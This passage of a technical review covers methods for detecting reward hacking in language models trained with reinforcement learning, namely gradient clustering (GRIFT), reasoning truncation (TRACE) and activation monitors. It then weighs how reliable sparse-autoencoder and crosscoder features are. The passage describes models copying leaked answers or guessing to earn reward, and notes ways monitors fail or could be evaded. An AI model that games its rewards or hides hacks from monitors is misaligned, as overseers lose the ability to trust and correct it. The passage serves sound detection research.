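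The score depends on the scale of the fingerprints, so it is not a calibrated probability. Doubling the length of every fingerprint would leave the groups unchanged but raise the squared distances to 1.6 and 4.8, and the same answer would score 0.04. A cutoff of 0.5 is safe because it picks the nearer centre at any scale.

### How much supervision the labels add

To name the groups, the researchers take the 16 answers closest to each centre and have GPT-5.3, standing in for a human expert, label each one genuine, a hack or unclear. They give it the problem and the written reasoning but don't tell it what the loophole is. They then label the group with the larger share of genuine answers as the non-hacking group.

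The method uses these 32 labels only to tell which group is which, not to set the boundary between them, so it needs far less supervision than a classifier trained on labelled answers. But if the judge ranks the two groups in the wrong order, every answer receives the wrong label. After 20 training steps in maths, the judge considered 55% of the central answers genuine in one group and 31% in the other, which is a narrow margin with only 16 examples per group.

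The judge also overestimated the share of genuine answers. In code, its estimate for the non-hacking group was 94% to 100%, compared with 55% to 59% from hint-swapping. It still ranked the groups correctly, because only about 9% of answers in the other group were genuine.

The researchers also used some supervision in the design, by comparing clustering methods on labelled maths answers. K-means had an accuracy score of 0.75 with two groups and 0.63 with four. Someone facing an unknown loophole would have no labels for that comparison and would have to rely on the usual checks for whether clusters are real.

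### Results on three tasks

The maths task uses the disguised problem ID, and the code task includes a solution in the prompt. The logic task uses multiple-choice questions from law school admission tests. It has no planted leak, but a model can earn reward by guessing. Hint-swapping provides the correct labels in maths and code. In logic, GPT-5 classifies the reasoning in each response as sound or unsound.

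The accuracy score is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are correctly flagged) and recall (the share of relevant answers that the method finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

GRIFT was compared with two other methods. One was a text monitor, a language model that checks the reasoning for cheating. The other was TRACE, which measures how early in its reasoning the tested model could have earned the reward.

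| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | Text monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | about 80% | about 60% | about 40% |
| Code | about 80% | about 60% | about 10% |
| Maths, early in training | 67% to 77% | at most 53% | at most 43% |

GRIFT is clearly ahead, but the comparison with the text monitor is uneven because GRIFT used GPT-5.3 to name its groups, while the monitor was a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion weights (32 billion for code).

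The absolute numbers are harder to interpret because F1 depends on how common hacks are. By step 30 of the logic training, 78% of answers were hacks, so flagging every answer as a hack would give an F1 of 88%. The contents of the groups are better evidence. After five steps of the maths training, 80% of the answers in the non-hacking group passed the hint swap, compared with 36% in the other group.

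The logic labels are less reliable than the others. GPT-5 had to reject any response with a material error, so honest reasoning that reached the right option despite such an error was labelled as hacking. Model judges also miss many hacks. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, experts with doctorates labelled 300 solutions in maths, physics and chemistry, and a panel of model judges found only 61% of the hacks the experts had confirmed. Based on the published rates, the experts had labelled about a third of the panel's flagged solutions as clean. GPT-5 may do better on logic questions, but a score of 80% against its labels is weaker evidence than 80% against labels from hint-swapping.

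Gradients seem to add useful information beyond what activations provide. Early in the maths training, GRIFT reached an F1 of 77%, compared with 65% for clustering activations from the same five layers and 58% for clustering embeddings of the text. Hacks and genuine answers were about equally long, so GRIFT wasn't just measuring length. A linear classifier trained on labelled activations scored only 49%. A supervised method would normally do better than unsupervised clustering on the same activations, so the classifier may have been poorly fitted.

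The researchers also used GRIFT to choose answers for further training. They took a partly corrupted maths model, kept the correct answers that GRIFT considered genuine, and fine-tuned the model on them. Of the chosen answers, 88% passed the hint swap, compared with 71% of those chosen with TRACE. The model's accuracy without help from the leak rose from 30.5% to 37.1%, compared with 35.0% using TRACE and 32.0% using randomly chosen correct answers. A model trained without any leak reached 48.4%. The advantage over TRACE is modest in maths but larger in code, where the model reached 23.3% with GRIFT and 15.4% with TRACE.

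### When almost every answer is a hack

At step 20 of the maths training, when 92% of answers were hacks, GRIFT's F1 fell to 16%. This score is probably for detecting the few genuine answers, since flagging every answer as a hack would give an F1 of 96% for detecting hacks.

The paper attributes the fall to k-means, which tends to produce groups of similar size. Suppose 920 of 1,000 answers are hacks, and k-means splits the fingerprints into two groups of 500. Even if all 80 genuine answers end up in the same group, that group will also contain 420 hacks, so 84% of the answers labelled genuine will be hacks. Clusters of activations and text embeddings did about as badly, with F1 scores of 20% and 15%.

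The researchers argue that detection matters most before hacking becomes dominant, which is reasonable if someone monitors training from the start. Someone who receives only the finished model doesn't know what share of its answers are hacks and could easily trust a meaningless split. One remedy would be to add answers of known type, such as correct solutions to problems without a hint, until both kinds are common.

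Clustering can also use too few groups. On the logic task, a plot of the fingerprints showed roughly two clusters at step 10 and a third by step 25, while F1 fell from 83% to 77%. The third cluster might be another way of guessing or another way of solving, but k-means with two groups has to merge it with one of the others.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Wang and colleagues' TRACE method relies on the fact that a model copying an answer can give it before doing any reasoning. They cut off the model's reasoning at different percentages, insert the end-of-reasoning marker, and force the model to answer. In maths, they sample five answers at each cut and record the share that earns the reward. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the percentage of reasoning kept.

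Suppose the cuts are at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. A copying model might get 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, which gives an area of 0.95. A solver might get 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, which gives 0.33. An answer counts as a hack if its area is above the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

Wang and colleagues tested this on one model that answered some problems with a hint and others without. TRACE's F1 approached 100% in maths and was about 60% in code, while a text monitor scored about 70% in maths and less than 10% in code. TRACE still reached more than 80% in maths when only about a quarter of the training problems had contained a hint. It scored higher in maths here than in the comparison with GRIFT, at least partly because Wang and colleagues began measuring only once copying was earning the model extra reward. In code, it scored about the same in both comparisons.

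The TRACE score can also help find an unknown loophole. After k-means split the answers into two groups by score, a language model compared the groups and identified the problem ID as the leak. The model failed to identify the leak when the text monitor formed the groups. However, a visible leaked answer is probably easier to spot than most real loopholes.

A high TRACE score shows that the model could have answered early, but not that its full reasoning was unnecessary. A model forced to answer after 10% of its reasoning may fall back on a hint that it would otherwise have ignored. Wang and colleagues partly address this by giving the same hints to models trained without a leak, whose scores stayed low. But in the tests on a single model, the genuine answers included correct answers to problems without a hint, so some of the success may have come from detecting whether a hint was present.

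TRACE needs written reasoning to truncate, and one small code model learned to skip the reasoning. It also works only when the shortcut is easier than the task. On multiple-choice questions, a model can guess early whether or not it could have solved them. A model that keeps writing after it has found the answer will score high without cheating. A starting model that already copies raises the threshold. Penalising high scores during training may not help, since Wang and colleagues expect models to move the hack to the end.

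### Monitors that read activations

A monitor built on activations can work while the model is still writing. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tested this approach on three models with seven to eight billion weights. For each model, they fine-tuned one adapter on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They recorded activations from the last four layers and trained a sparse autoencoder for each layer, which rebuilds the activations from a few active units of a large dictionary. They then trained a linear classifier to predict from those units which adapter had produced a token. The monitor averages the classifier's probabilities over tokens and layers, and flags the answer if the average is at least 0.5.

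The monitor was tested on new adapters trained on mixtures with 5% to 90% reward-hacking examples. Its F1 against GPT-4o's labels for the finished answers ranged from 76% to 95%. Its average probability rose with the share of hacking examples, although it levelled off in Qwen. The signal was strongest early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's, so a monitor that read only the first few sentences would work better for Llama than for Qwen.

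This method needs a model that is known to hack, and it treats every token from that model as an example of hacking, including the harmless ones. The classifier could learn any difference between the two sets of training data, such as style. Its scores would then measure how much a new model resembles the hacking one, instead of identifying which of the new model's answers are hacks. The F1 scores don't rule this out, because flagging every answer from a model that hacks 77% of the time would already give an F1 of 87%. A better test would compare the monitor's scores for hacks and genuine answers from the same mixed adapter, on similar prompts.

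Wilhelm and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only one reward-hacking benchmark and that errors by GPT-4o may affect the results. A different kind of loophole might well produce different activations, and if the monitor missed it, the method would not reveal the failure.

### Grouping answers by what training does to them

*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, October 2026) defines strategies by how training on one answer affects the probability of others. Two answers are coupled if training on one makes the other more likely, and strongly coupled answers belong to the same strategy.

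For answer i to a question Q, let Uᵢ be the gradient of the log-probability of that answer. The coupling between answers i and j is the dot product of their gradients,

Kᵢⱼ = Uᵢ · Uⱼ.

A small training step on answer j, with learning rate η and reward signal Aⱼ, changes the log-probability of answer i by about η · Aⱼ · Kᵢⱼ. If η · Aⱼ is 0.001 and Kᵢⱼ is 200, the change is 0.2, which makes answer i about 22% more likely. With the same η · Aⱼ, a negative Kᵢⱼ would make answer i less likely.

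Two answers are neighbours if their coupling is positive and they have similar couplings with every answer in the set, meaning that corresponding values differ by at most a fraction ε of the set's largest coupling. Answers belong to the same strategy only if they have exactly the same neighbours. Huang and colleagues add this last condition because two answers can share a neighbour without being neighbours themselves.

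The condition produces tidy groups, but they depend on which answers are sampled. With A and B alone, each is the other's only neighbour, so they share a strategy. Adding C gives B a neighbour that A doesn't have, so A, B and C become three separate strategies. The researchers' ε of 0.05 is also strict if taken literally, because two answers that both have the longest gradient in the set would need a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

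Huang and colleagues tested whether the groups mean anything to a human reader. They took correct solutions to maths problems from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and had another language model name the method used in each. Coupling was much more positive between solutions with the same method than between solutions with different methods, where it was weak or negative. Shared wording may explain part of this difference, since two algebraic solutions contain many of the same phrases and training on one would make those phrases more likely in the other.

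Applying the definition takes a lot of computation because each answer needs a gradient as large as the model, and the gradients change as training continues. Huang and colleagues call direct tracking impractical and instead use a number that takes less computation, based on the model's output probabilities. It is about 1 when the answers in a batch pull the outputs in unrelated directions, and equals the number of answers when they all pull in the same direction. A rise can be a sign that one strategy is taking over, but the number doesn't group the answers by strategy.

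GRIFT's fingerprints come close to a practical version of this definition. Apart from the sign, a fingerprint is a compressed and rescaled U, restricted to adapters in five layers. The cosine similarity of two fingerprints therefore estimates how strongly training on one answer would reinforce the other through those adapters. GRIFT compares answers to different problems, whereas Huang and colleagues define strategies within a single problem. Both methods also seem to call for caution on mathematical grounds, because two answers can reinforce each other when they share a strategy, a topic or a writing style, and the size of the coupling doesn't show which.

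## Describe the difference with learned features, and test the features

Clustering can show that two runs have different activations, but not how they differ. A probe can identify a difference if somebody already suspected it and trained the probe to detect it. To find differences that nobody listed in advance, researchers train a second network to break activations down into features, many of which a person can describe in words. If only one of the two maths models had a feature for "the number in the problem ID", that model would probably be the one that copies.

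The same methods also produce convincing features from networks that have learned nothing, and two sets of features from one network can differ a lot. So a feature should pass several tests before it counts as evidence about strategy.

### A dictionary for one model

The basic tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which Wilhelm and colleagues used in their monitor. It assumes that a network represents each concept as a direction in the space of its activations. Any one text involves only a few concepts, so a network can represent more concepts than it has units. The activations for that text should then be a sum of a few directions, which the autoencoder is trained to find.

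Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form. For a list of activations x, an encoder computes

z = f(W·x + b),

where W and b are trained weights and f is a function such as ReLU that sets most entries of z to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activations as

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m·d_m + c,

where c is a constant list of numbers. Each entry of z is a latent, and its decoder vector d is the direction that the latent adds to the activations when it is active. Latents greatly outnumber the model's units. Korznikov and colleagues used 32 times as many, which made 73,728 latents for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights.

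Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m).

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, increases with the latents' activity and is weighted by λ. Decoder vectors usually have a fixed length of 1, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening d. A newer version called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k most active latents for each input. BatchTopK keeps the n·k largest activations across a batch of n inputs, so a complicated input can use more latents than a simple one.

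The objective doesn't depend on how later layers use a concept. Suppose two concepts often occur together and give the activations (3, 1). Two latents, one for each concept, reconstruct this exactly with a penalty of 3 + 1 = 4. A single latent pointing along (3, 1) also reconstructs it exactly, with a penalty of √10, or about 3.2. Training may therefore merge the concepts even if the model uses them separately.

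To find out what a latent responds to, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and ask a language model to describe them. They then give a language model only the description and ask it which new texts activate the latent. The accuracy of its answers is the latent's explanation score.

### A dictionary for two models

A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a sparse dictionary for two models at once. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder computes one list of latent activities f₁, f₂ and so on from their combined activations. Each latent has two decoder vectors, one for each model. The reconstructions are

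ĥ_A = Σ f_j·a_j + c_A and ĥ_B = Σ f_j·b_j + c_B,

where a_j and b_j are the decoder vectors of latent j. In the original version, training minimises

‖h_A − ĥ_A‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B‖² + λ Σ f_j(‖a_j‖ + ‖b_j‖).

If a latent helps to rebuild only model B, then a_j is useless, and the penalty should shrink it to zero. The lengths of the two vectors thus indicate where a latent belongs. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use the score

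Δ_j = ½ · (1 + (‖b_j‖ − ‖a_j‖) / max(‖a_j‖, ‖b_j‖)).

The score is 0 for a latent found only in A, 0.5 for one equally strong in both, and 1 for one found only in B. They count latents below 0.1 or above 0.9 as specific to one model and those from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared. The score also depends on the overall scale of the activations. If B's activations were 1.5 times as large as A's, every shared latent would score about 0.67, so it makes sense to bring the runs to the same scale first.

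To compare two runs with equal reward, one would give both the same texts, train a crosscoder on their activations, and read the latents with scores near 0 or 1. As with any comparison of activations, the texts should include diagnostic problems, such as maths problems with a wrong ID, and they should include many because dictionaries tend to miss rare features. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and most rare. Three of the four kinds of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Yet all four explained about 71% of the variance. For ten runs, a single crosscoder with ten decoders could replace the 45 crosscoders needed to compare each pair separately.

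Even a perfect crosscoder might miss the difference between the two maths models. Both can read the ID, and both probably inherited the ability to represent a number in that position, so the latent for the ID would count as shared even though only one model's answer depends on it. Minder and colleagues also point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that is new to the fine-tuned model from an old one that becomes active in different situations.

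It is still unclear how well this would work in practice. Minder and colleagues compared a base model with its chat version. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reports that earlier crosscoder work had shown its value only for pairs like that one. The paper itself compares models from different developers. None of these experiments compared two runs that earn the same reward, so using crosscoders for this is a proposal based on results from related problems.

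### Shared concepts that look specific

Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and its chat version. With the L1 penalty, 3,176 latents looked specific to the chat model based on their decoder scores, but most were not. They trace these errors to two faults in the objective.

They call the first one complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model whenever it occurs, and λ is 1. If the latent contributes an amount u to the base model's reconstruction, the cost is

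(0.4 − u)² + u,

which is lowest at u = 0. For the chat model the cost is (1 − v)² + v, which is lowest at v = 0.5. The base decoder vector therefore vanishes and the latent gets a score of 1, although the concept is 40% as strong in the base model as in the chat model.

The other fault, latent decoupling, can occur even when a concept is equally strong in both models. A single shared latent with two decoder vectors of length 1 has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 at unit activity. Two separate latents, one for each model, have the same total penalty and reconstruct the activations equally well. Both solutions therefore score the same on the objective, but the second represents the same concept as one latent specific to the base model and another specific to the chat model. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with identical directions.

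To detect both faults, they developed a test called latent scaling. It takes a latent that looks specific to the chat model and finds the multiple β of its chat vector that best fits the base model's activations. It does the same for the chat model's activations and computes the ratio

ν = β_base / β_chat.

A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. In the shrinkage example, ν is 0.4. The researchers also computed the ratio separately for the part the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed. A high ratio in the missed part points to shrinkage, because the base model has the concept but its reconstruction lacks it. A high ratio in the reconstructed part points to decoupling, because other latents already cover the concept.

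BatchTopK largely fixed the problem. It has no penalty on the length of decoder vectors, so nothing pushes a weak but useful vector to zero. It also limits how many latents can be active, which discourages splitting a concept into two latents when one shared latent would use only one of those places. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, most latents that looked specific to the chat model passed the latent scaling test. Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in chat models from Meta's Llama 3 family and in models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning for reasoning and medical knowledge. The reasoning and medical models are the closest to the fine-tunes discussed here, though each comparison was still between a model and its own fine-tune.

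### Checking latents by their effect

A latent can be specific to one model without affecting its behaviour. To test whether selected latents affected behaviour, Minder and colleagues added their chat vectors to the base model's middle-layer activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, to measure how far this hybrid's next-token probabilities were from the chat model's. If adding some latents reduces the divergence a lot, those latents account for much of the difference in behaviour.

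With the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the 3,176 latents with the highest decoder scores reduced the divergence by 50% near the start of the response, while the other half reduced it by only 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, the top half by decoder score did no better than the other half, and sometimes worse. But when the researchers ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as the BatchTopK crosscoder's top half. So the L1 crosscoder contained useful latents, but ranking by decoder score didn't pick them out.

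Both crosscoders missed a large part of the difference between the models. Swapping in all their latents reduced the divergence by 78% near the start of the response but by only 59% over the full response. Over full responses, swapping in the crosscoder's reconstruction error for the chat activations reduced the divergence slightly more than swapping in the reconstruction itself. Reasoning models give their answers after long solutions, so a crosscoder might well miss a model's switch from solving to copying.

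Much of the difference also came from formatting. About 40% of the latents specific to the chat model were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Using the chat model's activations only at those markers worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the most specific half of the latents. Two equal-reward runs that format their answers differently could likewise produce many run-specific latents that reflect real differences but are unrelated to how the runs solve problems.

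### Models with different architectures

Teams sometimes fine-tune two unrelated base models on the same task, and the units of these models have no common roles even before fine-tuning. Jiralerspong and Bricken adapted the crosscoder for such pairs. In their dedicated feature crosscoder, each latent belongs from the beginning to model A, model B or both. The crosscoder rebuilds each model's activations from that model's own latents and the shared ones. They introduced this design because an ordinary crosscoder tends to favour shared latents. In an ordinary crosscoder comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, the 500 latents most biased towards Llama still had Qwen vectors about an eighth as long as their Llama vectors on average.

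They first tested the design on artificial activations with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model. The new crosscoder recovered more of these exclusive concepts than the ordinary one did, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. It usually also produced more false positives, such as shared concepts assigned to one model. Every kind of crosscoder learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones, so one with too little training might miss a real difference between the models.

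With real models, the method found a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's views and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. Adding the Qwen latent's direction to the activations, or subtracting it, changed how much Qwen censored its answers on sensitive topics. Adding the Llama latent's direction made Llama assert American superiority, but subtracting it had no clear effect. In another pair of models, the method found a latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls whether the model refuses to reproduce copyrighted text.

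As a check that didn't use the crosscoder, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They translated each latent's direction through the map, steered one model with the original direction and the other with the translated one, and had a language model rate how similar the effects were. More latents from the dedicated crosscoder than from the ordinary one had effects that didn't carry over. A poor map could also explain a failed transfer, but they used the same map for both kinds of crosscoder.

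Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that for a safety audit, missing a difference is worse than raising a false alarm. That seems reasonable if someone follows up each alarm. But the dedicated crosscoder reserves a fixed share of its dictionary for each model, and training fills that share whether or not the models differ in any interesting way. Reserving 5% of 131,072 latents produces thousands of candidates before anyone has shown that the models differ. K-means has the same problem, since it will divide even a uniform cloud of points into clusters.

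A sensible control is to train a crosscoder the same way on two runs known to share a strategy. If comparing two solvers yields 300 latents that look specific to one run, and comparing a solver with a copier yields 320, the second count is not evidence of a different strategy. Individual latents may still be informative if they relate to the ID and never appear when two solvers are compared.

### Train the dictionary again

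The simplest test of a latent is to retrain the dictionary with another seed and check whether the latent reappears. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this for single-model autoencoders, keeping the model and the data the same. Because latents have no natural order, Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one dictionary with one in the other to maximize the average similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

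For a small model, Pythia-160M, two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents trained with different seeds shared 42% of their latents. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, only 30% were shared. Adding more seeds helped slowly. With nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in any one still appeared in none of the others.

These results make it risky to train a separate dictionary on each run and look for latents that only one run has. At the rate found for Llama, two identical models would appear to differ in about 92,000 latents. A clear description doesn't help much in judging whether a difference is real, because some unmatched latents had excellent descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases and had an explanation score of 0.865, compared with an average of 0.72. Its closest match in the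 other dictionary responded to short groups of characters inside longer words.

Stability across seeds depends on the training settings. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with larger dictionaries and more with longer training. Autoencoders with the L1 penalty were more stable than TopK ones, and earlier studies of smaller L1 dictionaries had found more than 90% of latents in common. BatchTopK crosscoders avoid the false differences that L1 creates, but they may be less stable because BatchTopK is related to TopK. Paulo and Belrose didn't test crosscoders, which compare both models within one dictionary and so don't require matching latents between dictionaries. A crosscoder still needs retraining with another seed, since the list of model-specific latents may change.

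Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, each with 16,384 latents. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. Most latents reappeared in nearly every dictionary, a smaller group in almost none, and few fell in between.

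The researchers then removed stable and unstable latents from the reconstruction and compared the damage. They removed four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their descriptions but in only 11% of those for stable latents.

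Ignoring unstable latents could still be a mistake, because Gerasimov and colleagues measured their average effect on ordinary text, where a latent for leaked answers would rarely be active. Such a latent could have almost no effect on average and still determine the model's response to every problem with a leaked answer.

A latent can also seem to disappear when the dictionary has only divided the same space in another way. Suppose one dictionary describes a three-dimensional space with its three axes and another uses

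(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3 and (2, −1, 2)/3.

These directions are also at right angles to each other and cover the same space. But their largest cosine similarity with any axis is about 0.67, so no pair passes a threshold of 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues argue that much seed dependence is like this, with different seeds learning different directions that cover the same space. They found that the directions of unstable latents were concentrated in a smaller part of the activation space than those of stable latents, and that this part was similar across seeds.

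Some of that similarity would occur by chance. The unstable latents' directions had an effective dimension about 60% that of the full space, and any fixed 60% of the dimensions captures about 60% of a random vector's squared length. A classifier provides better evidence. It was trained to recognise unstable latents from their decoder vectors in one dictionary and worked almost as well on dictionaries with other seeds, so the unstable directions must have something in common. Before calling a latent absent from a run, one should therefore check whether a few of that run's latents can together rebuild its direction.

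### Random models and random dictionaries

A repeatable latent can still reflect the model's input text rather than anything the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with randomized weights. They sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder and had a language model describe them.

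In many settings, explanation scores for random models were similar to those for trained ones, particularly in the larger models. In another control, each word had a new random representation every time it occurred, and scores fell to about chance. This suggests that random models have explainable latents because a random network still responds similarly each time the same word occurs. A dictionary can therefore find a latent for that word even though the network can't do anything useful with it.

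Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct tokens activated each latent. In trained models, latents became less tied to single tokens in later layers, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few. A latent that responds to the letters "ID" could therefore appear in a network with no strategy. A latent that responds when the number in the ID equals the number in the model's working would be more interesting, because no single token determines whether it activates. Explanation scores alone would not show this difference between the two latents.

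Korznikov and colleagues left the language model as it was and randomised parts of the dictionary. In their closest match to an ordinary autoencoder, decoder vectors started out random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values throughout training. These are their headline results on a scale where 1 is the best score:

| Measure | Fully trained | Decoder kept near random start |
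|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Explanation score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last measure comes from the RAVEL benchmark. One of its tests changes the latents for "Paris" so that the model outputs Japan as the city's country but still outputs French as its language.

The match is striking but less damning than it first appears. The dictionary was only partly random, because its encoder was free to learn and a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that start. When the researchers froze the decoder completely, the variance explained fell to 0.58 and the score for editing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The frozen dictionary's score for predicting concepts still matched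 the trained dictionary's in one comparison, at 0.70, which they attribute to size. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by luck.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current measures can't confirm that features are meaningful, but they say explicitly that this isn't a verdict against sparse autoencoders. They didn't run the controls on crosscoders, although the same method would apply. A team comparing two runs could freeze the decoders of its own crosscoder in this way and count how many convincing differences still appear.

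### What the benchmarks detect

The measures used to compare dictionaries can fail in other ways too. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested six benchmarks from SAEBench, a standard collection. One test shuffled the decoder vectors of a good Gemma-2-2B autoencoder among its latents, so each latent was active on the same texts as before but added the wrong direction to the activations. Another version replaced the autoencoder's weights with random ones and kept the typical number of active latents the same.

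| Benchmark | Intact | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Sparse probing, larger version | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Explanation scores | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Three benchmarks didn't detect the shuffled decoder at all, because they only use information about when latents are active. Crosscoders label a latent as shared or specific by the length of its decoder vectors, so a high explanation score is not evidence that the label is right.

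Two of the benchmarks that did react also have problems. Targeted probe perturbation removes latents linked to one category, such as a profession, and checks whether a classifier for that category gets worse by more than classifiers for related ones. Spurious correlation removal trains a classifier on biased data, for example where all the doctors are men, and checks whether removing the latents for gender reduces the bias. When 500 latents were removed, both scores fell as the autoencoders received more training, which would imply that untrained ones are better. Chanin also built artificial data with known features and a perfect dictionary for it. At the usual setting, spurious correlation removal ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. The effect of shuffling the decoder on targeted probe perturbation is also less clear than the table suggests, because the intact score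 of 0.046 had a standard deviation of 0.029 between repeats.

RAVEL gave a clear and fairly repeatable signal, but Chanin couldn't test it on the artificial data because it needs a real language model. It was also the benchmark on which Korznikov and colleagues' partly random dictionary did as well as the trained one. So although RAVEL detects a completely wrong decoder, it can miss one that has barely moved from its random start.

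Small differences between benchmark scores are also hard to trust. When Chanin trained four similar kinds of autoencoder with three seeds each, a different kind scored highest for each seed on several benchmarks. A team could choose between dictionaries more reliably by testing them on runs with known strategies.

### Several explanations that all fit

An analysis can find effects that don't exist. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found small regions of its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the effect in a BERT model with random weights, where some activation patterns were significantly correlated with whether a film review was positive.

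This mistake is easy to make with a dictionary because it has so many latents to test. If one tests 100,000 latents for a link with copying at the 5% significance level, about 5,000 will pass even if no link exists. Correcting for the number of tests solves this part of the problem. However, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that some effects exceed chance and still appear in a randomised network, so the network must also be compared with a control network. The control could be a fully random network, a network with one random block, or an early checkpoint, and it serves the same purpose for features as a null model does for clusters.

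Some ambiguity remains even without noise. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched a network small enough that they could list its possible explanations. It had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be built as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a", so a network that computes it could be using either method.

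They found 85 parts of the network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own, and these parts had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each as logic gates. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. They tested each place with interventions. If changing a step changed the algorithm's answer, the corresponding change in the network had to change the network's answer in the same way. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, in a total of 159 places.

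XOR has only four possible inputs, so many explanations can fit by accident. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but larger networks had more. As the hidden layers grew from two to five units, the median number of gate interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. In a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone. They acknowledge that large language models may be different, but think someone would have to show why.

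An explanation can be much better than an arbitrary one even if it is not unique. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tested circuits that researchers had found in language models against formal criteria, such as whether every part of the circuit is necessary. The circuits fell short of the ideal but did much better than random parts of the model.

### When a missing latent counts as evidence

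Defenders of learned features can accept most of these results. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations, without assuming that it lists the features the model uses. Méloux and colleagues describe a similar position, in which an explanation is good enough if it helps predict and control the model. In physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the same motion in different terms, and physicists can use either without rejecting the other. The Qwen latent for political censorship may likewise belong to only one of several valid descriptions of the model, but steering with it still changes what the model writes.

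This defence is strong for claims about what a latent does, but not for claims that a latent is missing. If adding a direction makes a model copy the ID, that result holds however another dictionary divides the space. But a latent that appears in run A and not in run B with one pair of dictionaries may appear in both runs, or neither, with another pair. Such a difference is therefore weak evidence of different strategies until repeated dictionaries, random controls and interventions all support it.

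Training several dictionaries on the same run can make a latent's absence much stronger evidence of a difference between runs. Suppose the runs are fine-tunes of one base model, so that their directions are comparable, and a team trains five dictionaries on run B. If a latent normally reappears in 95% of dictionaries, the chance that all five miss it is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. Among 16,384 such latents, one would expect about 0.005 to go missing by chance. For latents that reappear 75% of the time, the chance is about 1 in 1,000, so about 16 of the 16,384 would go missing. For a latent that reappears only 30% of the time, the chance is 17%, so its absence would be almost no evidence of a difference.

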